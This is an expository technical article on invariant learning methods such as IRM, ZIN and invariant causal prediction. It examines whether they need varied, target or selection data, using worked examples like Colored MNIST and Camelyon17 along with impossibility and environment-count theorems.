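# Whether invariant learning across environments requires out-of-distribution training data

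## What invariant learning is, and three kinds of out-of-distribution data

Invariant learning is a family of machine-learning methods for finding features whose relation to the correct answer stays the same when the source of the data changes. A model that relies on such features should keep working on data unlike its training data. The methods find these features by comparing data from several sources. The phrase "requires out-of-distribution training data" can mean three different things: that the training data must come from several sources that differ from one another, that developers need data from the place where they will use the model, or only that they need some data that differs from the training data for tuning.

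Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, illustrates the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution tasks with a translation program trained on United Nations documents. Translating other United Nations documents is an in-distribution task, because the same process generated the training and test sets. The task becomes out-of-distribution if the program is tested on requests from the public, which have more colloquial phrasing and different word frequencies. He adds that nobody can solve the out-of-distribution problem without assumptions, because the test data might have nothing to do with the training data. Invariant learning assumes that some features keep their relation to the answer everywhere.

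Hospitals are the standard practical example, since they differ in their patients and in how they stain and scan tissue. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with real-world shifts, includes Camelyon17, where the model has to tell whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The dataset has 455,954 patches from five hospitals. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary image network on three of the hospitals. Its accuracy was 96.6% on held-back patches from those three, and 78.7% and 67.3% on the two hospitals left out of training. Guessing would give 50%, since tumour and normal patches are equally common.

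Each hospital here is an environment (a "domain" in many papers), meaning a source of data or a condition of collection that has its own distribution. The network was trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training. ERM pools all the training examples and minimizes their average error, ignoring which environment each came from.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can go wrong. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying the landscape, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the label is the same in every environment considered. The landscape is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training, but its relation to the label changes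 between environments. Suppose pasture appears in 80% of cow pictures from one country and 90% from another. Landscape predicts well in both countries but not equally well. This difference is a clue that landscape is spurious, which a learner can use if it compares the countries but which ERM loses by pooling their data.

### Varied training data, target data and selection data

Varied training data comes from two or more environments that differ from one another, and none of them needs to be where the model will be used. Slides from three hospitals that each stain them differently would qualify, but two random halves of one hospital's archive would not, because both halves follow the same distribution. Most methods also need environment labels, such as a record of which hospital each slide came from. Common practice often destroys this information. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that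 the handwriting samples used for MNIST, a well-known set of digit images, came from different writers under different conditions, and that the makers of MNIST then shuffled them so that the training and test sets held a similar mix of writers.

Target data comes from the shifted environment on which the model will be judged. A hospital about to adopt a tumour detector could send the developers a few thousand of its own slides, probably without diagnoses. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes two research fields by whether the learner has such data. In domain generalization, the learner gets labelled data from several training environments and faces a new one at test time. Domain adaptation adds unlabelled inputs from the new environment, so it only works for developers who know where the model will be used before they finish training it.

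Selection data is held-out data that developers use only to choose settings or to decide when to stop training. Suppose a fourth hospital provides labelled slides, and the developers test twenty finished models on them and keep the best one. The slides influence which model is kept, even though no model trained on them. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) describes the usual Camelyon17 split, in which three hospitals supply training slides, a fourth supplies validation slides and a fifth supplies the out-of-distribution test. Developers can also select a model without data from another hospital, as Vadlamani and colleagues did when they chose which version of their network to keep by its accuracy on held-back patches from the three training hospitals.

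Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three ways to make this choice:

- Pool some held-back data from every training environment and keep the model that does best on the pool. This needs no shifted selection data, but it assumes that the test environment resembles the training ones.
- Leave out one training environment at a time, train on the rest, and keep the settings with the best average on the environment left out. The shifted selection data then comes out of the varied training data.
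- Choose on labelled data from the test environment itself. They call this an oracle, limit each algorithm to 20 looks, and do not regard it as a valid way to run a benchmark.

With the oracle, the selection data and target data are the same, so a paper can describe a method as needing no target data even though some was used to set it up. Whether a result "used out-of-distribution data" often depends on whether the oracle was used.

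### Invariant causal prediction

The statistical idea predates its use on images. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, wanted to know which of $p$ measured variables directly cause a target $Y$. They start from a property of causes: the distribution of $Y$ given all its direct causes does not change when someone interferes with the other variables, so long as nobody interferes with $Y$ itself. In the linear version, they assume a set of variables $S^*$ and a vector of coefficients $\gamma^*$, nonzero only on $S^*$, such that in every environment $e$

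$$Y^e = \mu + X^e\gamma^* + \varepsilon^e .$$

Here $\mu$ is a constant, and the noise $\varepsilon^e$ has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of the variables in $S^*$. The variables $X^e$ can have any distribution, which can differ between environments.

$S^*$ is unknown, so the method tries every subset $S$ of the variables. For each one, it regresses $Y$ on $S$ and tests, at significance level $\alpha$, whether the coefficients and the spread of the residuals are the same across environments. It discards the subsets that fail and outputs the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

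One of their examples uses gene-knockout experiments to test whether the activity of one gene, YPL273W, predicts that of another, YMR321C, in the same way across two environments. The first environment had undisturbed cells, and the second had cells in which experimenters had disabled genes other than these two. YMR321C's activity varied clearly more in the second environment, so the empty subset, which contains no predictors, failed. Once they conditioned on YPL273W's activity, the difference between environments was no longer significant, so the subset containing that gene passed.

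With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the output contains no variable from outside $S^*$. This is because the intersection lies inside $S^*$ whenever the test does not reject $S^*$, and a valid test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$. The guarantee holds for any set of environments, but it only protects against false discoveries, so the output can miss real causes or be empty.

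With only one environment, the method's estimated set of causes will be empty with high probability. There is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes, which makes the intersection of all passing subsets empty. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes the method can identify, and pooling environments can only shrink it. Peters and colleagues also considered splitting a single dataset into artificial environments, using a variable that $Y$ does not influence. This preserves the protection against false discoveries, but they left open whether it lets the method identify any causes.

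So this method relies on varied training data and uses no target data. It does not carry over to images, for two reasons. It needs variables that are individually meaningful, which pixels are not, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, reaching about a million with 20 variables.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) for neural networks, which learn their own features from raw input, and they also loosened the condition. In one of their examples, $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, so $X_1$ is a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ is an effect. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

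A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on both variables gives $X_2$ a weight of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is 0.91 in one environment and 0.95 in the other. ERM therefore relies almost entirely on $X_2$, and its error has no upper limit in environments where an outside intervention sets $X_2$ to an arbitrary value. Invariant causal prediction does not solve this problem, because the noise in $Y$ differs between the environments and the subset containing only $X_1$ therefore fails its test. IRM requires only that the best predictor be the same in both environments, even if the noise differs.

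To state this for a network, split the model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. Write $R^e(w\circ\Phi)$ for the average error of the combined model in environment $e$, and $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ for the set of training environments. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}.$$

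The outer level is the familiar search for the $\Phi$ and $w$ with the lowest total error. The inner level is in the constraint, which allows a pair only if no other classifier $\bar w$ using the same features would do better in any single training environment. A representation that includes the landscape breaks this constraint, because the best weight to put on "green" differs between the two countries.

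Solving this directly is expensive, since checking one candidate $\Phi$ means refitting a classifier in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues first considered a penalty on the distance between $w$ and each environment's own best classifier. In their small example that penalty jumps at exactly the invariant solution, so gradient-based training has no slope to follow there. The version they settled on, called IRMv1, is

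$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\bigl\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\bigr\|^2 .$$

$\Phi$ is now the whole model and outputs a score, and the classifier $w$ is a single number, fixed at 1.0, that multiplies the score. The gradient term $\nabla_{w|w=1.0}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)$ measures how the error in environment $e$ would change if one scaled all the scores slightly up or down. Unless it is zero, some other $w$ would do better in that environment, which the constraint forbids. Squaring the gradient makes deviations in either direction count, and the number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how heavily invariance is weighted against low error. At $\lambda = 0$ the formula reduces to ERM.

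We can fix $w$ at a single number because a flexible $\Phi$ can absorb whatever the classifier would have done. *Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that this loses nothing for linear models. For nonlinear models, a zero penalty does not guarantee invariance, and even in the linear case, IRM's guarantees depend on how many training environments there are and how they differ.

### Colored MNIST

The experiment that made IRM well known uses digits whose colour is misleading. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST as follows:

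1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, the one the model has to predict.
3. Colour the image red or green according to the final label, but use the wrong colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other, 90% in the test environment.

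Because of the flips in step 2, a classifier that recognizes every digit perfectly and uses only shape is right 75% of the time in all three environments, which is the most an invariant model can achieve. A classifier that uses only colour does better in the training environments, where it is right 80% and 90% of the time, but it is right only 10% of the time in the test environment. The label noise makes the task hard. With clean labels, shape would predict perfectly, and ERM would gain much less from using colour.

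The table gives the original 2019 accuracies, averaged over ten runs of a small network.

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ceiling for shape alone | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied mostly on colour, which its objective rewards. IRM's accuracy was more than 16 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher in the test. Its test accuracy was still about 6 points below that of a network given no colour information.

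An example shows how the penalty produces this. A model that uses only colour, trained on the pooled data with the usual cross-entropy loss, does best by putting 85% probability on the label that the colour suggests. In the environment where colour is right 90% of the time, the model is underconfident. Scaling its scores up would reduce the error, and the derivative is about −0.087. Where colour is right 80% of the time, the model is overconfident and the derivative is about +0.087. No single level of confidence above 50% makes both derivatives zero. A model that uses only shape can put 75% probability on its answer, which is the right confidence in both environments, so its penalty is zero.

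The squares of these derivatives are only about 0.0075, and the colour reader has a lower ordinary loss, roughly 0.42 against 0.56. So at any $\lambda$ below about 18, the colour reader has the lower total and the penalty fails to remove colour. Developers have to pick a $\lambda$ well above that, and whether they do depends heavily on the data they use to choose it. If they picked $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-back images from the two training environments, they would prefer the colour reader, which scores 87.4% against 70.8%. The varied training data contains enough information to show that colour is spurious, but the most natural way to tune the method on that same data would favour a model that still uses colour.

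IRM is designed to use varied training data but no target data, so no image from the 90% environment enters its objective. Arjovsky and colleagues contrast this with domain adaptation methods that force features to have the same distribution in the source and the target. In one of their counterexamples, put in terms of hospitals, half the patients are ill in the source hospital and nine in ten are ill in the target hospital, and the hospitals are otherwise the same. A classifier that does well in the source labels half the patients there ill. Matching the feature distributions makes it label half the target patients ill too, so it must be wrong about at least 40% of them. (The paper gives its accuracy as at most 20%, which looks like a slip, since the arithmetic gives 60%.) Ordinary training on the source hospital would have worked. Access to target data therefore doesn't always help, because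 a method can use it to impose the wrong kind of invariance.

### The performance objection and the fairness objection

The performance objection is that collecting varied training data and enforcing invariance across it does not improve accuracy over ERM, or even reduces it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's strong results with plain ERM give this objection some initial support. The fairness objection is that the requirement is unfair, and people who raise it may mean either of two separate things.

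A comparison between methods is fair if every method had the same access to data, including the data used for tuning. If researchers tune an invariant method on the test environment but tune ERM without it, the invariant method may win for that reason alone. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn that readers can easily credit the algorithm with a difference that came from the tuning.

The other is group fairness, meaning equality between groups of people in some measure of a model's errors or calibration (how well its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies). It comes up because groups of people can serve as environments. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest using groups this way at the end of their paper, so that an invariant predictor would rely on features for which the best way to treat similar individuals is the same in every group. Koh and colleagues include a dataset of online comments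 in which the environments are the demographic identities mentioned in each comment, such as Muslim, female or Black. They score a model for detecting toxic comments by its result on the identity where it does worst. The objection is that a predictor can be invariant across groups and still make far more mistakes about one group than another.

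## Proofs about a single training distribution

In the Colored MNIST experiment, IRM had environment labels. Shuffled datasets such as the original MNIST contain every environment but have no such labels. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proved that no method can find the invariant feature from such a dataset without extra information or assumptions.

### Two processes that produce the same data

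They start with an example that strips Colored MNIST down to three quantities: shape, colour and label, each of which is 0 or 1. Shape "matches" the label when the two have the same value, and likewise for colour. Two environments supply half of the data each. Either of these processes could have produced it:

- **The shape process.** A fair coin decides the shape. The label matches the shape 75% of the time in both environments. Colour then matches the label 80% of the time in environment 1 and 90% in environment 2. Shape is invariant and colour is spurious, as in Colored MNIST.
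- **The colour process.** A fair coin decides the colour. The label matches the colour 85% of the time in both environments. Shape then matches the label 80% of the time in environment 1 and 70% in environment 2. Colour is invariant and shape is spurious.

When the data from the environments is pooled, colour matches the label in (80 + 90)/2 = 85% of it under the shape process, the same as under the colour process. Shape matches the label in (80 + 70)/2 = 75% of the pooled data under the colour process, the same as under the shape process.

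Equal rates for each feature separately would not be enough, since the features might still match the label in different combinations. The table gives the rate of each combination. The two matches are independent within an environment, so their rates multiply. For instance, under the shape process, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of examples in environment 1.

| Which features match the label | Shape process: env. 1, env. 2 | Pooled | Colour process: env. 1, env. 2 | Pooled |
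| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 60%, 67.5% | 63.75% | 68%, 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 15%, 7.5% | 11.25% | 12%, 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 20%, 22.5% | 21.25% | 17%, 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5%, 2.5% | 3.75% | 3%, 4.5% | 3.75% |

Each row also splits evenly between label 0 and label 1, because both processes start from a fair coin and treat the two values alike. Each pooled column therefore describes the whole distribution for its process, and the two columns are identical. A learner trained only on pooled data must produce the same model whichever process generated the data.

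That model will fail under one of them. In a test environment where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time, a classifier that uses colour is right 10% of the time if the shape process is real and 85% if the colour process is. A classifier that uses shape is right 75% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second. No rule, even a randomised one, can guarantee more than about 55% accuracy in both cases.

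With environment labels, it is easy to tell the two features apart, because only one matches the label equally often in both environments.

### The impossibility theorem

Lin and colleagues then show that the example is typical. Their theorem assumes that the invariant features are the direct causes of the label, and that the label depends on them and on independent noise. The input may scramble the invariant and spurious features together as long as no information is lost. The data is a mixture of several environments, and the learner sees inputs and labels but no record of the environment. The spurious features must also have some relation to the label. (The printed condition is $P(X_s, Y) \neq 0$, which presumably means this.)

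Under these assumptions, there is always a second process that generates the same pooled distribution but has a different set of invariant features, including at least one that is spurious in the original process.

The proof swaps the roles of the two kinds of feature. Write $V$ for the invariant feature, $S$ for the spurious one and $Y$ for the label. Any joint distribution can be factored in either order:

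$$P(V)\,P(Y\mid V)\,P(S\mid Y,V) \;=\; P(V,S,Y) \;=\; P(S)\,P(Y\mid S)\,P(V\mid Y,S).$$

The left side describes a process that draws $V$, generates the label from $V$ and then generates $S$. The right side describes one that draws $S$ first, generates the label from $S$ and adds $V$ last. Lin and colleagues construct the second process explicitly, using a fresh uniform random number to pick a label with the correct probability given $S$. In the example, their process draws a colour and sets the label equal to it whenever the random number is below 0.85. If there are several invariant features, Lin and colleagues swap only one.

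The general proof reproduces the pooled distribution but does not specify how to divide it into environments. For $V$ to count as spurious in the swapped process, its relation to the label has to change across environments. The example shows how this can happen by treating a pooled rate of 75% as the average of 80% in one environment and 70% in another. Pooled data cannot rule out such a division.

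The theorem does not depend on sample size, because it is about the distribution, and a larger sample only estimates that distribution more precisely. Lopez-Paz (2026) claims more broadly in *Against All Likelihood*, an essay on truth and invariance, that "more i.i.d. data may only reinforce bias", where i.i.d. data means independent draws from one fixed distribution.

The theorem allows for added assumptions. A developer who knows that shape causes the label, for example, can rule out the colour process. Every method that claims to work on pooled data must rely on some assumption of this kind, stated or not, and Lin and colleagues ask that future papers state theirs.

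### Swapping colour and shape

To test this on images, Lin and colleagues built MCOLOR, a counterpart to Colored MNIST in which colour determines the label, apart from 15% noise, and digit shape is the spurious feature. In the test environment of both datasets, the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time.

They compared ERM and IRM with two methods that don't use environment labels. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) uses an ordinary model's errors to guess the environments, then looks for features that are invariant across them. Learning from failure (LfF) trains a second network with extra weight on the examples that a first network gets wrong. The reference row shows results for ERM trained on the invariant feature alone.

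| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST: training | Colored MNIST: test | MCOLOR: training | MCOLOR: test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invariant feature only | No | 75.2% | 72.1% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| ERM | No | 86.4% | 14.5% | 86.3% | 80.1% |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4% | 66.4% | 84.9% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | No | 72.5% | 67.2% | 74.0% | 17.8% |
| LfF | No | 76.7% | 21.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |

EIIL did slightly better than IRM on Colored MNIST but very poorly on MCOLOR. ERM and LfF did poorly on Colored MNIST and well on MCOLOR, because they relied mainly on colour in both datasets and colour is the right feature only in MCOLOR. ERM relies on whichever feature is more predictive, so its 80.1% on MCOLOR is no evidence that it can detect invariance.

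For the three methods without environment labels (leaving aside the reference row), training accuracy is almost the same on the two datasets: 86.4% and 86.3%, 72.5% and 74.0%, 76.7% and 76.6%. One would expect this if the pooled data is the same and each method learns much the same classifier from it. IRM's training accuracy changes from 71.4% to 84.9% because it uses the environment labels, which are the only difference between the datasets.

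The guarantee in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL, 2020) assumes that the initial model relies only on the spurious feature. EIIL fails on MCOLOR because the initial model there relies mostly on colour, which EIIL then treats as the spurious feature to remove.

### Auxiliary information in place of environment labels

Lin and colleagues propose a compromise between full environment labels and none. Data that nobody has divided into environments often comes with extra information, such as the date of a measurement or the latitude and longitude of a satellite image, which may indicate where the divisions lie.

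Their method, also called ZIN, learns the division and the invariant model together. Call the auxiliary information $Z$. A function $\rho$ looks at $Z$ and assigns each example, possibly in fractions, to one of $K$ environments, with $K$ set to 2 by default. As in IRM, $\Phi$ is the representation and $w$ the classifier. $R$ is the average error over all the data, and $R_{\rho^{(k)}}$ is the part of it that comes from inferred environment $k$. The objective is

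$$\min_{w,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w,\Phi)+\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w,\Phi)-R_{\rho^{(k)}}(w_k,\Phi)\bigr].$$

The bracket turns IRM's constraint into a penalty by measuring how much an environment would gain from its own classifier $w_k$ instead of the shared $w$. The maximization over $\rho$ searches for the division that makes this gain largest, which exposes features whose relation to the label changes with $Z$. The minimization then penalizes $\Phi$ for using those features.

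This works only if $Z$ meets two conditions. Both are stated in terms of conditional entropy $H(Y\mid\cdot)$, the uncertainty left about the label $Y$ once the quantities after the bar are known.

- **$Z$ must preserve invariance.** Once the invariant features are known, no division based on $Z$ may reveal anything more about the label: $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$.
- **$Z$ must expose every spurious feature.** For each spurious feature $X_s^k$, some division based on $Z$ must change its relation to the label, so that $H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C$ for some $C>0$.

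Suppose that, in the shape process, environment 1 is the first half of a year and environment 2 the second half, and that each image has a date. Given the shape, 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label remain, with or without the date. Given the colour, 0.610 bits remain without the date and 0.595 with it. The date meets both conditions, but it reduces the uncertainty given colour by only about 0.014 bits. The penalty weight $\lambda$ therefore has to be large, above about 24, before a model that uses shape alone scores better than one that uses both shape and colour.

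Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions and with a suitable $\lambda$, the two conditions are sufficient for the method to select exactly the invariant features. They also prove that each condition is necessary, because the method discards an invariant feature if $Z$ violates the first and keeps a spurious one if $Z$ violates the second. The proofs cover selecting from a list of features and recovering linearly mixed features, but like IRM's guarantees, they do not extend to general neural networks.

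In a simulation with time as the auxiliary variable, ZIN performed almost as well as IRM given the true environments, which were the two halves of the period. The invariant feature matched the label 90% of the time, while the spurious feature matched it 99.9% of the time in the first half and 70% in the second. The lowest accuracy across four test environments was 85.4% for ZIN, 85.5% for IRM, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL.

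Another simulation tested what happens when the conditions fail. Each example had a location with two coordinates, and the strength of the spurious correlation varied only along the second. The table gives the lowest accuracy over four test environments for different choices of $Z$. ERM's lowest accuracy in the same setting was 16.6%.

| Auxiliary information | Preserves invariance | Exposes the spurious feature | Lowest test accuracy |
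| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both coordinates | Yes | Yes | 77.3% |
| Second coordinate only | Yes | Yes | 77.2% |
| First coordinate only | Yes | No | 16.8% |
| The input itself | No | Yes | 26.0% |
| The input and the label | No | Yes | 58.9% |

With the uninformative coordinate, the method did no better than ERM. The last two rows are relevant to attempts to avoid auxiliary information by dividing the data according to its own inputs and labels. Such a division can leak the label, which makes even an invariant feature appear to change between environments. Lin and colleagues point out that EIIL falls into this category, since it weights every example individually.

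Results on real data are more mixed. In one task, models were trained to classify land cover from satellite measurements outside Africa, then tested in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% with location as auxiliary information and 62.5% with climate variables, compared with 58.3% for ERM and 64.8% for EIIL. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result to climate variables violating the first condition, since climate itself helps predict land cover.

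In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to detect smiling when smiling was correlated with gender. With one of seven annotations (such as "young" and "eyeglasses") as $Z$, the lowest test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With all seven it rose to 67.3%, still short of the 75.0% that IRM reached using gender labels. The paper's rules exclude causes and effects of the label, but one of the seven annotations, "high cheekbones", is probably an effect, because smiling raises the cheeks.

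To check the first condition in practice, a developer has to know how $Z$ relates to the label once the invariant features are fixed, but the method is supposed to find those features. The developer therefore needs some prior causal knowledge from outside the data.

### Attempts to do without auxiliary information

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, tried to remove this dependence on prior knowledge. Their method, TIVA, searches the inputs themselves for features that are statistically independent of the label and uses those as $Z$. Independence can be tested on pooled data. The justification assumes faithfulness, meaning that two quantities are independent only if the causal graph implies it. A feature that is independent of the label then can't be an effect of it, so it preserves invariance.

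As Tan and colleagues state, this does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because they have added assumptions. Besides faithfulness, they assume that the inputs contain features that are independent of the label but expose every spurious feature. The shape-and-colour example has no such features. Neither shape nor colour is independent of the label, and the only function of the two that is independent of it is whether they agree, which they do 67.5% of the time for either label. But shape and agreement together determine colour, so agreement gives information about the label once shape is known, which breaks the first condition. Agreement by itself is independent of the label only because faithfulness fails.

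TIVA's results were mixed. On land cover it reached 68.3%, ahead of ZIN. On CelebA its better version had a lowest accuracy of 60.3%, behind ZIN with seven annotations but ahead of EIIL's 50.5%. In the hardest time-based simulation, both versions had a lowest accuracy of about 35%, compared with ZIN's 64.7%.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023) posed a more direct challenge in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*. They study graphs, such as molecules, in which one part has an invariant relation to the label and another part has a spurious one. They first prove a parallel impossibility result. If the invariant part matches the label 80% of the time in both of two environments, and the spurious part matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other, then both parts match it 80% of the time in the pooled data, and nothing distinguishes them.

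Chen and colleagues then propose two assumptions in place of auxiliary information. The first is that every spurious part's relation to the label must vary across the training environments. The second is that the order of strength between invariant and spurious parts must be the same in every environment, with no ties. They claim that the second assumption resolves the counterexample in *ZIN*.

The assumption about which feature is stronger does not seem to distinguish the two processes. In the shape process, the spurious feature is stronger in both environments (80% and 90% against 75%). In the colour process, the invariant feature is stronger in both (85% against 80% and 70%). Each process keeps a consistent order and satisfies both assumptions, yet the two produce identical pooled data. The assumption removes ties, but this example has none. Chen and colleagues' theorem also has a condition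 on how an assistant model splits the data, and that condition would have to distinguish the processes.

The GALA method performed well in experiments. On synthetic graphs where the spurious part was stronger (90% against 70%), its accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 42.7% for ERM. Where the invariant part was stronger (80% against 60%), GALA reached 84.3% and ERM 77.3%. But the four synthetic datasets didn't include a pair with the strengths of the invariant and spurious parts swapped, which is the test EIIL failed.

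*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) describes the general trade-off. A method that relies only on differences between environments needs environments that differ. One environment may be enough if the developer also knows enough about the form of the invariant relationship, for example that it belongs to a narrow class of functions. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' theorem, because such knowledge can rule out the swapped process.

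### What the theorem implies for environment labels and target data

Environment labels solve the shape-and-colour example, but they don't make every problem solvable in practice. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct cases with as few as two labelled environments in which the data determines the invariant feature. An exhaustive search finds the feature from a moderate number of samples but takes exponential time. They show that any fast algorithm for finding it would also solve a search problem that they assume to be hard. That assumption is unproven, and the result covers worst cases, so it is weak evidence of how often this difficulty arises in real data.

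The theorem also gives no reason to think that invariant learning needs target data, because it rules out learning from the pooled distribution alone. On MCOLOR, IRM succeeded in the test environment using only two labelled training environments.

Even in this example, unlabelled target data would not show which process is real. Suppose it is the shape process, and developers collect unlabelled images from the test environment, where colour matches the label 10% of the time. They can measure only how often shape and colour agree, which is 30%. The colour process would also give 30% if shape matched the label about 21% of the time there, so the data fit both processes. A few dozen labelled images from the test environment would settle the question, since colour would match the label in about 10% of them under the shape process and about 85% under the colour process. Developers could use those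 images purely as selection data, to choose between a shape classifier and a colour classifier.

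## Proofs about how many environments are needed and how different

Environment labels let a learner compare environments, but comparing only two may leave several features that all look stable. The number of environments needed to rule out features that only look stable depends on the method and on the new environments where the model will be used.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a theorem about IRM with linear models. Suppose the input is $d$ numbers that mix invariant and spurious features linearly, and the representation keeps $r$ independent combinations of them. If there are more than $d-r+d/r$ training environments and they differ enough, any predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across every other environment the theorem allows.

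"Differ enough" has an exact meaning here. Write $X^e$ for the inputs in environment $e$ and $\varepsilon^e$ for the noise in the label. For every nonzero vector $x$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[X^eX^{e\top}\bigr]x-\mathbb{E}\bigl[X^e\varepsilon^e\bigr],$$

one per environment, must span more than $d-r$ dimensions. Two random halves of one dataset give the same vector, so the second half adds nothing. Environments that really do differ almost always pass, because the exceptions form a set of measure zero.

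The required number of environments grows with the size of the input. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a representation that keeps 10 combinations of them would need more than 165,000 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic. In their simulations with 10 causes and 10 effects of the target, the theorem requires more than 12 environments, but with only three, IRM still estimated the weights more accurately than ERM, usually by orders of magnitude. The three environments differed greatly, with one source of noise having standard deviations of 0.2, 2 and 5. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect, but did not prove, that two environments are enough whenever only the causal features can give matching predictions in both.

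### A threshold for linear models

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found the exact number for one model of how the data arises. The label $y$ is $+1$ with some fixed probability and $-1$ otherwise. Two groups of features then depend on it:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I),\qquad x=f(z_c,z_e).$$

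The features in $z_c$ are invariant, with the same mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ in every environment. The $d_e$ features in $z_e$ are environmental, so their mean and variance can change with the environment. The learner observes these features only through $x$, a mixture of the two groups that loses no information. It has environment labels and unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments, so small samples can't explain a failure.

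When $f$ is linear, the outcome depends on whether $E$ exceeds $d_e$:

- If $E>d_e$, then under mild conditions every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint (and has a nonzero classifier) ignores the environmental features completely.
- If $E\le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, some representation satisfies the constraint while using environmental features, and its training error is lower than that of the best invariant predictor. IRM minimizes training error among the representations that satisfy the constraint, so it prefers this one.

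Suppose, for example, that a tumour detector can use one invariant feature and two environmental ones, stain darkness and scan brightness. The noise in each feature has standard deviation 1, and half the slides show tumour. Tumour raises the invariant feature by 1 in every hospital. It raises darkness by 3 and brightness by 1 in hospital A, and darkness by 1 and brightness by 3 in hospital B. Normal tissue lowers each feature by the same amount that tumour raises it.

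Neither environmental feature is stable by itself, but their sum rises by 4 in both hospitals. The best weight on the sum is the same in both, so IRM does not rule it out. In a hypothetical third hospital, tumour lowers darkness by 3 and brightness by 1.

| Features used | Accuracy in hospitals A and B | Accuracy in the reversed hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invariant feature only | 84.1% | 84.1% |
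| Sum of the environmental features only | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Both | 99.9% | 1.0% |

IRM selects the last row. Linear ERM does too, because the two hospitals are symmetric in the example, so the pooled data favours neither darkness nor brightness. The second row illustrates another of the paper's theorems, that a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and still outperform the invariant predictor in training.

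Adding a training hospital where a tumour raises both environmental features by 1 would solve the problem. The sum of the two features rises by only 2 there, so its best weight is different than in the other hospitals. Each environment adds one equation that a false combination must satisfy, and with two environmental features, three environments are enough to rule out every false combination.

This threshold is lower than the earlier one. With 10 invariant and 1,000 environmental features, Arjovsky and colleagues' formula gives 1,101 environments even if the input has no other dimensions, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' gives 1,001. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that IRM fails below their threshold. But 1,001 is far more than the five hospitals in Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect real data to have many more environmental features than environments.

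### Nonlinear models and coverage

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the number of environments alone does not guarantee invariance. They construct a representation using balls in the space of environmental features. Each ball is centered on the mean of one class in one training environment and is large enough to hold nearly all the examples of that class there. The representation outputs only the invariant features inside the balls. Outside them, it outputs all the features, and the classifier on top behaves exactly like ERM's.

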